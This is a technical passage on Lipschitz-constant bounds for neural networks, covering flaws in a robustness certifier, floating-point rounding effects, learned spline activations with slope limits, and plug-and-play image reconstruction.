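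Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with $A_0=W$ and repeatedly computes $A_{k+1}=A_k^\top A_k$. Each step squares every singular value, so the spectral norm of $W$ is the $2^k$-th root of the spectral norm of $A_k$. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and this gives

$$\|W\|_2\;\le\;\|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k} .$$

For the same diagonal matrix, the successive bounds are 2.062, 2.002 and 2.000004. For any 128-by-128 matrix, the starting value can be up to 11.3 times too large, but after 12 rounds the bound is at most 0.06% too large. Stopping early makes the certified radius somewhat smaller, but it is still valid.

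In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that the difference matters in real software. They identified three flaws in the code that GloRo uses to certify predictions.

The worst flaw was in the power iteration. To rescale its vector to length 1 after every round, the program divides it by its length plus $10^{-9}$, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are tiny, this term outweighs the length, so the vector shrinks and the estimated norm comes out too low. To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last, which hardly affects the network's true Lipschitz constant. GloRo reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found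 adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

Another flaw was in how the program handled ties. When all the scores were equal, it treated every class as the winner, found no rival to compare and certified the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by searching for an input whose scores are all zero. The last flaw was that, for weights near $10^{-38}$, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly 0, so the program certified everything.

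Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at some radius, no input within that radius changes the predicted class. The program uses Gram iteration, rounds its square roots upwards, tracks the error from truncated digits and calculates with exact fractions. The proof assumes a few standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

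Soundness reduced the certified radii very little. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code, and attacks showed that the true share could not exceed 97.46%. GloRo's estimates were thus nearly right for a network that nobody had tampered with. The verified program was slow because it used exact fractions. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, but certifying each output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

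### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function of real numbers. A deployed network rounds after every operation, usually to float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs, so the function the computer evaluates has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Murray tested whether this breaks the verified certificates. It does for ordinary networks, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, his search found no certified test image with a differently classified image nearby, because most certificates have margins larger than the rounding errors.

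Someone who controls the weights can remove that protection. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the hidden values lose most of their precision. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classifies differently. Murray refuted 370 certificates on CIFAR-10 in the same way, or 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss counterexamples, so the real numbers may be higher.

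A larger $L$ would not help, so Murray subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. He certifies a radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every rival class,

$$\text{computed gap}-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{centre}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0 .$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of that gap in exact arithmetic. The term $E_{\text{centre}}$ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the gap at the input, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ is an upper bound on it at every other input within $\varepsilon$ of that one. Both are computed by tracking the worst-case error through the layers. Running the network once more in a more precise format can tighten them. The table shows the certified robust accuracy of the three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained.

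| Data | Radius | Accuracy | Exact arithmetic | Rounding included | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while $L\varepsilon$ shrinks with the radius. CIFAR-10 image vectors are about 200 times as long as the radius. On a handwriting data set where that ratio was 35, a network of the same design lost only about one percentage point. In the 16-bit format float16, the method certified nothing.

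Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate he had found. It also cut the 19-hour computation for CIFAR-10 to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on the rounding error. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. Tobler and colleagues' program is verified, but its theory leaves out the network's own rounding.

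Both the Dafny specification and Murray's theory would need further work to handle learned activations. The specification allows only ReLUs. The theory allows any Lipschitz activation that maps 0 to 0 and causes no rounding of its own, such as the absolute value. A learned spline usually causes rounding, because it multiplies by slopes such as 0.37, and it may not map 0 to 0.

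## Training with the bound as a penalty

A large Lipschitz bound makes certified radii small, so Aziznejad and colleagues try to keep the bound low during training. They add the weight and activation norms from the bound to the training loss, so gradient descent lowers them while fitting the data.

For $M$ training examples $(x_m,y_m)$, they minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}E\bigl(y_m,f(x_m)\bigr)+\sum_l\mu_l\|W_l\|_F^2+\sum_l\lambda_l\sum_n\|\sigma_{n,l}\|_{\mathrm{BV}^{(2)}} .$$

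The first term measures how badly the network fits the data, for example by the squared error. The second is ordinary weight decay, and the third adds up the BV(2) norms of all activations. The positive constants $\mu_l$ and $\lambda_l$ set the strength of the penalties. The search space is unusual because each activation may be any function in BV(2), so every neuron adds infinitely many unknowns.

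### Why linear splines are enough

Theorem 3 of Aziznejad and colleagues is a representer theorem, which shows that a search over an infinite family of functions has a solution with finitely many parameters. Under mild conditions on the loss and the weight penalty, the training problem has a minimiser in which every activation is a linear spline with at most $M$ knots.

To see why, take an optimal network and feed it the $M$ training inputs. Each neuron then maps $M$ inputs to $M$ outputs. Replace one neuron's activation with another curve through the same $M$ points. Every later layer still receives the same values, so the data term doesn't change, and neither does the weight penalty. If the new curve also keeps the old values at 0 and 1, only TV(2) can change. The original activation must therefore have the smallest TV(2) of all curves through these $M+2$ points.

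Joining the points with straight lines and extending the two outer lines to infinity achieves this minimum. Between two neighbouring points, the slope of any curve must either equal the average slope somewhere or jump across it. From one gap to the next, the slope must therefore change by at least the difference between the two averages, and the slope of the joined lines changes by exactly that much. The two outermost points need no knots, so at most $M$ knots remain. We can make this replacement at every neuron without increasing the training objective.

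Fewer knots are often enough. The slopes between consecutive points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(3,\tfrac32)$ are 0, ½ and 1. Joining the points with straight lines takes two knots and gives a TV(2) of 1. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5)$ passes through all four points with the same TV(2) and only one knot, at $x=1.5$, where there is no data point.

*Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* shows that the slopes of all curves with the smallest TV(2) stay within the range of the average slopes between neighbouring points, so no other curve through the points can have a smaller Lipschitz constant. The penalty thus removes unnecessarily steep pieces between data points, which the data term alone would allow. A steep piece can remain if two nearby inputs to a neuron need very different outputs.

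For a linear spline, TV(2) is the sum of the absolute values of the ReLU coefficients, so penalising it puts an $\ell_1$ penalty on them. This tends to make many coefficients exactly zero, because the penalty's gradient stays the same size however small a coefficient gets. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the coefficient, so small coefficients tend to stay nonzero. In practice, activations trained with the TV(2) penalty usually have far fewer than $M$ knots.

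Unser penalised TV(2) alone and obtained at most $M-2$ knots. His replacement curve has to match only the $M$ data values, while a replacement under the full norm must also match the values at 0 and 1. This can add two knots, which hardly matters with a thousand examples.

The difference is larger when the penalty is very strong. Penalising TV(2) alone then turns every activation into a straight line, which leaves a linear network that can still be steep. The full norm also reduces the slopes of these lines, which makes the network less sensitive to its input.

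### When a best network exists

Unser's theorem describes the solution if one exists. Aziznejad and colleagues removed this condition in 2020, yet Ducotterd and colleagues later wrote that existence "is still an open problem in the unconstrained case". The two statements are compatible if "unconstrained" refers to Unser's problem, which penalises only TV(2) and doesn't limit the slopes. Ducotterd and colleagues make the remark while comparing their theorem with Unser's, and they take the final steps of their own existence proof from the 2020 paper.

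A small example shows what can go wrong with TV(2) alone. Suppose a network has to fit the points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. It has two layers of one neuron each, both weights are 1, and the activations are

$$\sigma_1(x)=\alpha x,\qquad \sigma_2(x)=\frac{|x|}{\alpha} .$$

For every positive $\alpha$ the network computes $|x|$ and fits the data perfectly. The first activation is a straight line with a TV(2) of 0, and the second has a TV(2) of $2/\alpha$, so the penalty approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows. It equals zero only if both activations are straight lines, but then the network is also a straight line and misses at least one of the points. No network is therefore optimal. Unser's fixed-length weight vectors do not prevent this, because the scale moves from one activation to the next.

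The full norm does. The norms of the two activations are $\alpha$ and $3/\alpha$, and with equal penalties their sum is smallest at $\alpha=\sqrt3$.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose some network has a total training objective of $A$. A network with a lower objective can't have an activation in layer $l$ whose norm exceeds $A/\lambda_l$, and its weights are limited in the same way. We can therefore restrict the search to networks with bounded weights, TV(2) and activation values at 0 and 1. A sequence of these networks whose objectives approach the lowest possible value has a subsequence that converges to a network in the set. This network attains the lowest value for two reasons. The outputs converge, because the Lipschitz bound restricts how much later layers can amplify small errors, and the norm of a limit is at most the lower limit of the norms along the subsequence.

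Bohra, Campos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Activation Functions in Deep (Spline) Neural Networks*, combine weight decay with a penalty on TV(2) alone. They quote Unser's theorem as a guarantee that a minimiser exists, but omit its condition. With two hidden layers, however, the example above carries over to their problem. A steep enough straight line can compensate even for weights close to zero, so the weight and TV(2) penalties can both approach zero without reaching it.

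Even if a best network exists, gradient descent may not find it, because the training problem is not convex. Unser points out that the spline argument also applies to local minima, so restricting the search to splines does not exclude better solutions there either.

### How the penalties balance

The training problem adds the norms of the weights and activations, whereas the Lipschitz bound multiplies them. The two are linked because scale can move between neighbouring layers. If we divide all activations in layer $l$ by a positive number $t$ and multiply the next weight matrix by $t$, the network computes the same function. Writing $\|\sigma_l\|$ for the sum of the BV(2) norms in layer $l$, the two affected penalties become

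$$P(t)=\mu_{l+1}\,t^2\,\|W_{l+1}\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_l}{t}\,\|\sigma_l\| .$$

At a local minimum of the training problem, no small rescaling can lower the cost, so the derivative of $P$ at $t=1$ must be zero. This gives Theorem 4 of Aziznejad and colleagues:

$$\lambda_l\|\sigma_l\|=2\mu_{l+1}\|W_{l+1}\|_F^2 .$$

So the activation penalty in each layer is twice the weight penalty in the next. The law does not apply to the last layer of activations because no weight matrix follows it.

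If a network is not yet balanced, the best rescaling satisfies $t^3=\lambda_l\|\sigma_l\|/(2\mu_{l+1}\|W_{l+1}\|_F^2)$. Substituting this value into $P$ gives

$$P_{\min}=3\left(\frac{\mu_{l+1}\lambda_l^2}{4}\right)^{1/3}\bigl(\|W_{l+1}\|_F\,\|\sigma_l\|\bigr)^{2/3} .$$

The expression in the last bracket is a pair of neighbouring factors from Proposition 3, the looser Euclidean bound. With the best scaling, the sum of the two penalties therefore depends only on that pair's contribution to the bound. Across the whole network, the penalties for different pairs still add, while the bound multiplies the pairs' contributions.

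In the small network that computes $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$, the activation norms add up to 6 and the second weight matrix has norm 1, so with $\mu=\lambda=1$ the two penalties total 7. The best rescaling, with $t=\sqrt[3]{3}\approx1.44$, lowers the total to 6.24 without changing the function or the Proposition 3 bound of 8.49. Some of the reduction in the penalty during training can therefore come from rescaling alone.

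The exponent of ⅔ also favours networks with few neurons. The same calculation applies to a single neuron and its outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons have the same incoming weights, activation and outgoing weights. We can merge them into one by doubling the outgoing weights. At the best scaling, the penalty for the merged neuron is $2^{2/3}\approx1.59$ times the penalty for one of the originals, whereas the penalty for keeping both is twice as large.

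*Representation Costs in Data Science* studies such minimisation over all parameters that produce the same function. For a single ReLU neuron $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$, minimising the weight decay $v^2+\|w\|_2^2$ over rescalings gives $2|v|\,\|w\|_2$, which is twice the neuron's Lipschitz constant. For ReLU networks of depth $L$, the paper proves that the minimised weight decay is the $2/L$ power of a quasi-seminorm, a measure of size that satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. Weight decay on a deep network therefore acts quite differently from a conventional norm penalty on the function the network computes.

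### Knots on a grid

The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of knots, but not how many to use or where to put them. Aziznejad and colleagues give every activation 21 ReLUs and let the $\ell_1$ penalty remove most of them. After training, they set more coefficients to zero, as long as the training error changes by less than 1%.

Bohra and colleagues place the knots on a uniform grid with spacing $T$, and give three reasons why shifted ReLUs are then awkward to use. Each ReLU keeps growing to the right of its knot, so its coefficient affects the whole curve beyond that point. Neighbouring ReLUs are almost the same function on a fine grid, which makes their coefficients hard to optimise. The time needed to evaluate an activation also grows with the number of knots.

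They therefore store the heights $c_k$ of the curve at the grid points. Inside the grid, the curve is a sum of triangular bumps called linear B-splines, each of which is zero beyond the neighbouring grid points. At most two bumps are non-zero at any input, so a finer grid does not slow down the evaluation. The ReLU coefficients are easy to recover as

$$a_k=\frac{c_{k+1}-2c_k+c_{k-1}}{T} ,$$

which is the change of slope at the $k$-th grid point. Both descriptions cover the same curves, and the penalty on TV(2) is still the sum of the $|a_k|$.

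### Classifying points in a disc

Aziznejad and colleagues kept their main experiment deliberately small. They drew 1,000 random points from the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and trained networks to recognise which points lay inside a disc of area 2, half the area of the square. All networks had one hidden layer and a sigmoid at the output. In the networks with learned activations, half of the hidden neurons started with the absolute value as their activation function and half with the soft-threshold.

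| Activation | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | 41 | 98.15% |
| Leaky ReLU | 10 | 41 | 98.12% |
| PReLU | 10 | 51 | 98.19% |
| Learned spline | 2 | 23 | 98.54% |

Two neurons with learned activations did slightly better than ten with any of the others. The accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, and Aziznejad and colleagues do not report how much they vary between training runs. The reduction in neurons is more impressive. Of the 23 parameters, seven are weights and the output bias, and the other 16 describe the two activations. Four of those 16 describe straight lines, which leaves 12 for active ReLUs. The total of 23 omits the positions of the knots, but including them would raise it only to 35, below the ReLU network's 41.

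The task suits learned activations unusually well. A point lies inside the disc if $x_1^2+x_2^2\le 2/\pi$, so two parabolas and a threshold solve the problem exactly. One neuron with a spline activation can approximate a parabola, whereas a ReLU network needs several neurons. With ten learned-activation neurons, the network had 66 parameters and reached 98.61%, only 0.07 percentage points more than with two.

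### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Aziznejad and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for the network with two hidden neurons, keeping $\mu$ at $10^{-4}$. Both the Lipschitz bound and the number of active ReLUs fell as $\lambda$ grew. The error hardly changed up to about $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and then rose sharply. They consider this value the best choice because it gives the lowest bound without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

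Finding it requires many training runs, so they propose a shortcut: choose $\lambda$ so that the balance law holds before training starts. The absolute value has norm 3 and the soft-threshold 5/2, so the norms of $N$ hidden neurons add up to $\tfrac{11}{4}N$. The usual random initialisation gives each of the $N$ output weights a variance of $2/(N+1)$, so their squares add up to $2N/(N+1)$ on average. Inserting both into the balance law gives

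$$\lambda=\frac{16}{11(N+1)}\,\mu .$$

For $N=2$ and $\mu=10^{-4}$ this is about $4.8\times10^{-5}$. Aziznejad and colleagues print $0.5\times10^{-5}$, about a tenth of what their formula gives, and the journal version has the same value. The slip does not affect their conclusion, since both values lie in the range where the error barely changes.

The balance law holds at every local minimum for any $\lambda$, because training can rescale the layers to satisfy it. The theorem therefore does not single out the $\lambda$ given by the shortcut formula, which only ensures that training starts near balance. This $\lambda$ is also about 20 times smaller than the critical value, so it allows a higher Lipschitz bound than this task requires.

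### More knots, and a test on MNIST

In a further experiment, Aziznejad and colleagues varied the number of ReLUs available to each activation, using the disc task and a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Each convolutional layer had two output channels, and all positions in a channel shared one activation, so the whole network learned only four curves. On both tasks, accuracy rose with the number of ReLUs and then levelled off, typically above that of ReLU and PReLU networks.

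Theorem 1 covers only fully connected layers, so as stated it does not apply to the convolutional MNIST network. The theorem can be extended because a convolution is linear and taking the maximum over separate patches never increases distances. However, the matrix of a convolution repeats each filter weight at every position, so its Frobenius norm is much larger than the filter's. Weight decay on the filters therefore penalises a smaller norm than the one in the bound.

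Results on larger networks are better evidence for learned activations than for this penalty. Unser cites experiments by Agostinelli and colleagues, who learned piecewise-linear activations with a fixed number of pieces. This reduced the error of a strong ReLU network of the time by a relative 9.4% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on CIFAR-100. They used at most a mild squared penalty on the coefficients and did not control a Lipschitz bound.

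Aziznejad and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks and computed no certified radii on either task, so their results show that networks with a penalised bound can be accurate and compact, but not that they resist adversarial examples. The penalty also does not fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises a high bound, and the bound is known only afterwards. Guaranteeing a constant of 1, for example, requires hard limits on the slopes and the weight matrices.

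## Learned activations with slope at most one

If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and every activation has a slope of at most 1, the layer-product bound is at most 1. A network built under these two limits is therefore 1-Lipschitz at every step of training, whatever the data. Multiplying its output by 5 gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5.

The limits also exclude some harmless networks. Applying the diagonal matrices diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2) in turn leaves every vector unchanged, but each has norm 2, which exceeds the limit.

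### Limiting the weights

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. For example, it turns the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and ½ into one with entries 1 and ¼. The largest stretch is now 1, but a movement along the second axis shrinks to a quarter of its length. Eight such layers in a row would shrink it by a factor of 65,536, and no later layer may amplify it.

Orthonormalisation avoids this loss by setting all singular values to 1. A square matrix then preserves every distance. One method, Björck iteration, repeatedly replaces $A$ by $A\bigl(I+\tfrac12(I-A^\top A)\bigr)$, which turns each singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of ¼ becomes 0.367, then 0.526, 0.716, 0.891, 0.983 and 0.9996. Brau and colleagues list several methods that need no iteration, including the Cayley transform $(I-B)(I+B)^{-1}$ with $B=\theta-\theta^\top$. The result is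 orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$, so training can adjust $\theta$ freely.

Pritchard and Parhi (2026) warn in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* that programs usually stop such iterations early to save time, which turns the guarantee into a heuristic. This happens with spectral normalisation, because power iteration that stops early underestimates the norm, and dividing by that estimate leaves the layer's norm slightly above 1. Björck iteration is safer for an ordinary matrix. It replaces each singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1 whenever $s$ does, so stopping early gives a matrix that is not quite orthogonal but still has a norm of at most 1. The starting matrix must also have a norm of at most 1, and dividing it by its Frobenius norm ensures this.

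### Limiting the slopes of a spline

For a PReLU, clipping the learned slope $a$ to the range from −1 to 1 is enough. A linear spline has many slopes, but they are easy to read off if we store the curve as Bohra and colleagues do, by its heights $c_k$ on a grid with spacing $T$. The slope between two grid points is the difference in height divided by $T$, so

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)=\frac1T\max_k|c_{k+1}-c_k| .$$

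The two outer pieces continue as straight lines, so the formula covers the whole real line. Storing heights keeps evaluation fast however many knots there are and saves memory. On a graphics card with 12 GB, Bohra and colleagues could train a 32-layer image classifier with at most 31 knots per activation when they stored shifted ReLUs, but they used 49 when they stored heights.

The first way of limiting these slopes came from Bohra, Perdios and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz-Controlled Activation Functions in Neural Networks*. They divide the whole curve by its steepest slope, just as spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its norm. A single steep piece then flattens all the others. Ducotterd and colleagues replaced this with SplineProj, which changes only the slopes that are too steep:

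1. Take the differences between neighbouring coefficients.
2. Clip each difference to the range from $-T$ to $T$.
3. Add the clipped differences up again to get a new curve.
4. Shift the curve so that its coefficients have the same mean as before.

Take $T=1$ and the coefficients $(0,2,2,1,3)$. Their successive differences are 2, 0, −1 and 2, and clipping turns them into 1, 0, −1 and 1. Adding these up from zero gives $(0,1,1,0,1)$, which has mean 0.6. We add 1 to each coefficient to restore the original mean of 1.6 and get $(1,2,2,1,2)$. The older method divides the original coefficients by 2, which gives $(0,1,1,\tfrac12,\tfrac32)$. This changes the slope of the third piece from −1 to −½, although −1 was allowed.

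SplineProj returns the nearest allowed curve when we compare slopes, but it does not return the nearest allowed coefficients. In the example, the nearest coefficients are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac32,2,\tfrac32,\tfrac52)$, at a distance of 1 from the original, while those SplineProj returns are at a distance of $\sqrt2$. Finding the nearest coefficients generally means solving a quadratic program for every activation after every training step. In the example, it would also change the two middle slopes from 0 and −1 to ½ and −½, whereas SplineProj keeps both.

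### Projecting inside the network

The standard way to enforce such a limit is to take a gradient step and then project the result back into the allowed set. Ducotterd and colleagues found this inefficient for neural networks. The gradient step is computed without regard to the limit, and the projection then undoes part of the step.

They instead leave the coefficients $c$ unrestricted and use the curve $\mathrm{SplineProj}(c)$ as the activation. For example, the stored coefficients can stay at $(0,2,2,1,3)$ while the network computes with $(1,2,2,1,2)$. The training loss is that of the restricted network, and backpropagation runs through the projection. This works because SplineProj is differentiable except where a difference equals exactly $T$ or $-T$. The loss does not depend on how far a difference exceeds the limit, so its gradient with respect to a clipped difference is zero. A clipped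 difference can still change during training because it shares coefficients with its neighbours.

Spectral normalisation and the Cayley transform are also part of the network. As Brau and colleagues note, the program has to evaluate and differentiate these maps at every training step, but it can store the resulting weights once training ends. The same is possible for splines. SplineProj needs little more than a running sum, which takes negligible time compared with restricting the weight matrices.

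The grid raises a practical problem. Its position is fixed before training, and the curve can bend only within it. If a neuron's inputs mostly fall outside the grid, its activation is practically a straight line. Ducotterd and colleagues therefore give every activation a trainable scale $\alpha$:

$$\tilde\sigma(x)=\frac1\alpha\,\sigma(\alpha x) .$$

With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, a grid from −0.1 to 0.1 stretches to cover −0.2 to 0.2. The curve becomes twice as wide and twice as high, so neither its slopes nor its TV(2) changes. This scale would have no effect on a ReLU or an absolute value, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x)/\alpha=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, and the same holds for the absolute value.

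### The training problem with hard limits

Ducotterd and colleagues still penalise TV(2), although they no longer need the penalty to control the slope. It favours curves with fewer linear pieces, whereas the slope limit alone would allow a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1, 20 corners and 21 pieces. With the penalty, they can start with a fine grid of knots, and training selects the few that are needed.

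For $M$ training examples, they minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}E\bigl(y_m,f(x_m)\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{l,n}\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma_{l,n})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma_{l,n})\le1,\ \|W_l\|_2\le1 .$$

Their representer theorem states that this problem always has a solution in which every activation is a linear spline with at most $M-2$ knots. Splines suffice because each activation can again be replaced by a linear spline that passes through the same data values with the smallest possible TV(2). This spline also respects the slope limit, because no curve through the same points has a smaller Lipschitz constant.

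The slope limit also helps guarantee that a minimiser exists. With TV(2) alone, the activations $\alpha x$ and $|x|/\alpha$ could make the penalty as small as desired as $\alpha$ grows. Now both slopes must be at most 1, so $\alpha$ must equal 1. The network's output at zero could still grow without limit, so the theorem requires a loss that tends to infinity as the output does. The squared error meets this condition, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, does not, because adding the same number to every class score leaves it unchanged.

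*Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* extends the result to any chosen range of slopes. If the range is 0 to 1, the activation never decreases. If the lower limit is positive, the activation has an inverse that is also a linear spline, so it suits invertible networks.

### Tests against fixed activations

Ducotterd and colleagues compared their splines with five other activations in 1-Lipschitz networks: the ReLU, the absolute value, the PReLU with a clipped slope, GroupSort and the Householder activation. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. The Householder activation reflects a pair of values across a learned line if the pair lies on one side of it. The absolute value, GroupSort and the Householder activation preserve the length of a gradient that passes through them, but the ReLU does not in general, and the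 PReLU does so only for some values of its slope.

The first test was to fit three functions on the interval from −1 to 1. One had slope 1 or −1 everywhere, one alternated between steep and flat pieces, and the third was the rapid wave $\sin(7\pi x)/(7\pi)$. Over 25 training runs per setting, the splines had the lowest typical error on all three functions, with either way of limiting the weights. The spline networks needed only 4 layers of 10 neurons, compared with 10 layers of 50 for the ReLU networks. However, each spline had 100 linear pieces, so most of the small network's parameters were in its activations. The new method also did much better than the older one that divides by the steepest slope, but it both changed the projection and added the trainable scale, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

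The second test estimated a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$W_1(P_1,P_2)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le1}\;\mathbb E_{P_1}[f]-\mathbb E_{P_2}[f] .$$

Any 1-Lipschitz network $f$ gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error, so a higher estimate means that the network came closer to the best $f$. The two distributions were real MNIST digits and digits from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against a second network that compares generated images with real ones. In a third test, Ducotterd and colleagues trained such GANs themselves, changing only the activations of the second network, which must be 1-Lipschitz in this type of GAN. They rated the generated digits by inception score, which is high if a classifier assigns each digit clearly to one class and all classes occur equally often. With ten classes,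 the maximum score is 10.

The last column of the table gives results for removing noise from photographs, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. An increase of one decibel means the mean squared error is about 21% lower. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Activation | Wasserstein, depth 3 | Wasserstein, depth 7 | Inception score | Denoising (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
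| ReLU | 0.727 | 0.960 | 1.88 | 36.10 |
| Absolute value | 1.190 | 1.406 | 2.19 | 36.58 |
| PReLU | 1.190 | 1.437 | 2.13 | 36.58 |
| GroupSort | 1.189 | 1.436 | 2.17 | 36.54 |
| Householder | 1.165 | 1.440 | 2.07 | 36.47 |
| Learned spline | 1.190 | 1.439 | 2.38 | 36.86 |

The ReLU clearly performs worst throughout. Its Wasserstein estimate at depth 7 is below that of every other activation at depth 3. The usual explanation, which Goujon (2026) summarises in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, is that a ReLU bends a function only by flattening part of it, and later layers cannot restore the lost slope.

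In the Wasserstein test, splines show no real advantage over PReLU, GroupSort and Householder, and at depth 7 the estimates are practically the same. This is unsurprising, because the best $f$ has slope 1 almost everywhere, which suits activations that preserve gradients. Splines have a clearer lead in inception score, but Ducotterd and colleagues do not report how much it varies between runs, and they regard the experiment as a comparison of expressivity rather than of image quality.

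The denoising test is more informative because it is closer to real use. The networks had eight orthogonal convolutional layers, and those with other activations had 68 channels instead of 64 to make up for the splines' extra parameters. In the column above, the noise had a standard deviation of 5 grey levels out of 255, so the noisy photographs had a PSNR of about 34.2 dB. The ReLU network improved on this by about 1.9 dB and the spline network by 2.7 dB. The spline network also performed best at noise levels of 10 and 15.

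Varying $\lambda$ shows that the splines needed few bends. Each activation could have up to 50 linear regions, and the table gives the average number left at the lowest noise level.

| $\lambda$ | Linear regions per activation | Denoising (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.24 | 36.85 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.21 | 36.86 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.07 | 36.82 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.02 | 36.63 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 1.00 | 35.15 |

A straight line has one region and every bend adds another, so an average of 1.21 regions means that at most 21% of the activations bend. The rest are straight lines, yet the network performs as well as with nine regions per activation. All activations started as the identity, so the penalty mainly had to keep them straight. A few neurons still used three or more regions, whereas a ReLU or an absolute value has only two. At $\lambda=10^{-2}$ almost no activations bend, and the network performs worse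 than one with ReLUs.

### Reconstructing images from noisy measurements

A denoiser with a known Lipschitz constant is useful in medical imaging, where the disturbance is measurement noise rather than an attack. A scanner records measurements $y=Hx+n$ of an image $x$, where $H$ describes the scanner and $n$ is noise. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) saves time by measuring only some of the image's spatial frequencies, so $H$ discards the rest and many different images fit the same measurements.

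Plug-and-play reconstruction uses a trained denoiser to choose among them. It alternates between a step that brings the image closer to the measurements and a step that removes noise:

$$x^{k+1}=D\bigl(x^k-\alpha H^\top(Hx^k-y)\bigr) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $D$ is the denoiser. If $D$ is an arbitrary network, this process may not converge, because each application of $D$ can amplify small errors.

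A Lipschitz constant of 1 is almost enough. Suppose that the measurements have no influence and $D(x)=-x$. This map is 1-Lipschitz, but the image flips its sign forever. Mixing in some of the unchanged image prevents this. Let

$$D=\beta R+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Id},$$

where $R$ is a 1-Lipschitz network, $\mathrm{Id}$ the identity and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $R(x)=-x$ and $\beta=\tfrac14$, every round now halves the image and it converges to zero. In general, for $\alpha$ below $2/\|H\|_2^2$, the process converges to an image that further rounds leave unchanged, provided that such an image exists.

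Ducotterd and colleagues also prove that the result is stable. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the final images for measurements $y_1$ and $y_2$. If $\beta\le\tfrac12$, then

$$\|Hx_1-Hx_2\|_2\le\|y_1-y_2\|_2 .$$

Noise in the measurements thus changes the measurable part of the image by at most the size of the noise. If $H$ is invertible, the whole image changes by at most $\|y_1-y_2\|_2$ divided by the smallest singular value of $H$. (Ducotterd and colleagues print the smallest singular value of $H^\top H$ instead. That fails for $H=2$ and $D=\mathrm{Id}$, where the image changes by half as much as the measurements, but the printed bound allows only a quarter.) In accelerated MRI, $H$ is not invertible, and the inequality does not limit how much the image can change at the frequencies that the scanner skipped.

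A second result covers the whole image for any $H$, but needs a denoiser whose Lipschitz constant $K$ is strictly below 1. The final images satisfy $x_i=D\bigl(x_i-\alpha H^\top(Hx_i-y_i)\bigr)$. For a suitable step size the matrix $I-\alpha H^\top H$ stretches nothing, so

$$\|x_1-x_2\|_2\le K\|x_1-x_2\|_2+K\alpha\|H\|_2\|y_1-y_2\|_2 ,$$

$$\|x_1-x_2\|_2\le\frac{\alpha\|H\|_2K}{1-K}\,\|y_1-y_2\|_2 .$$

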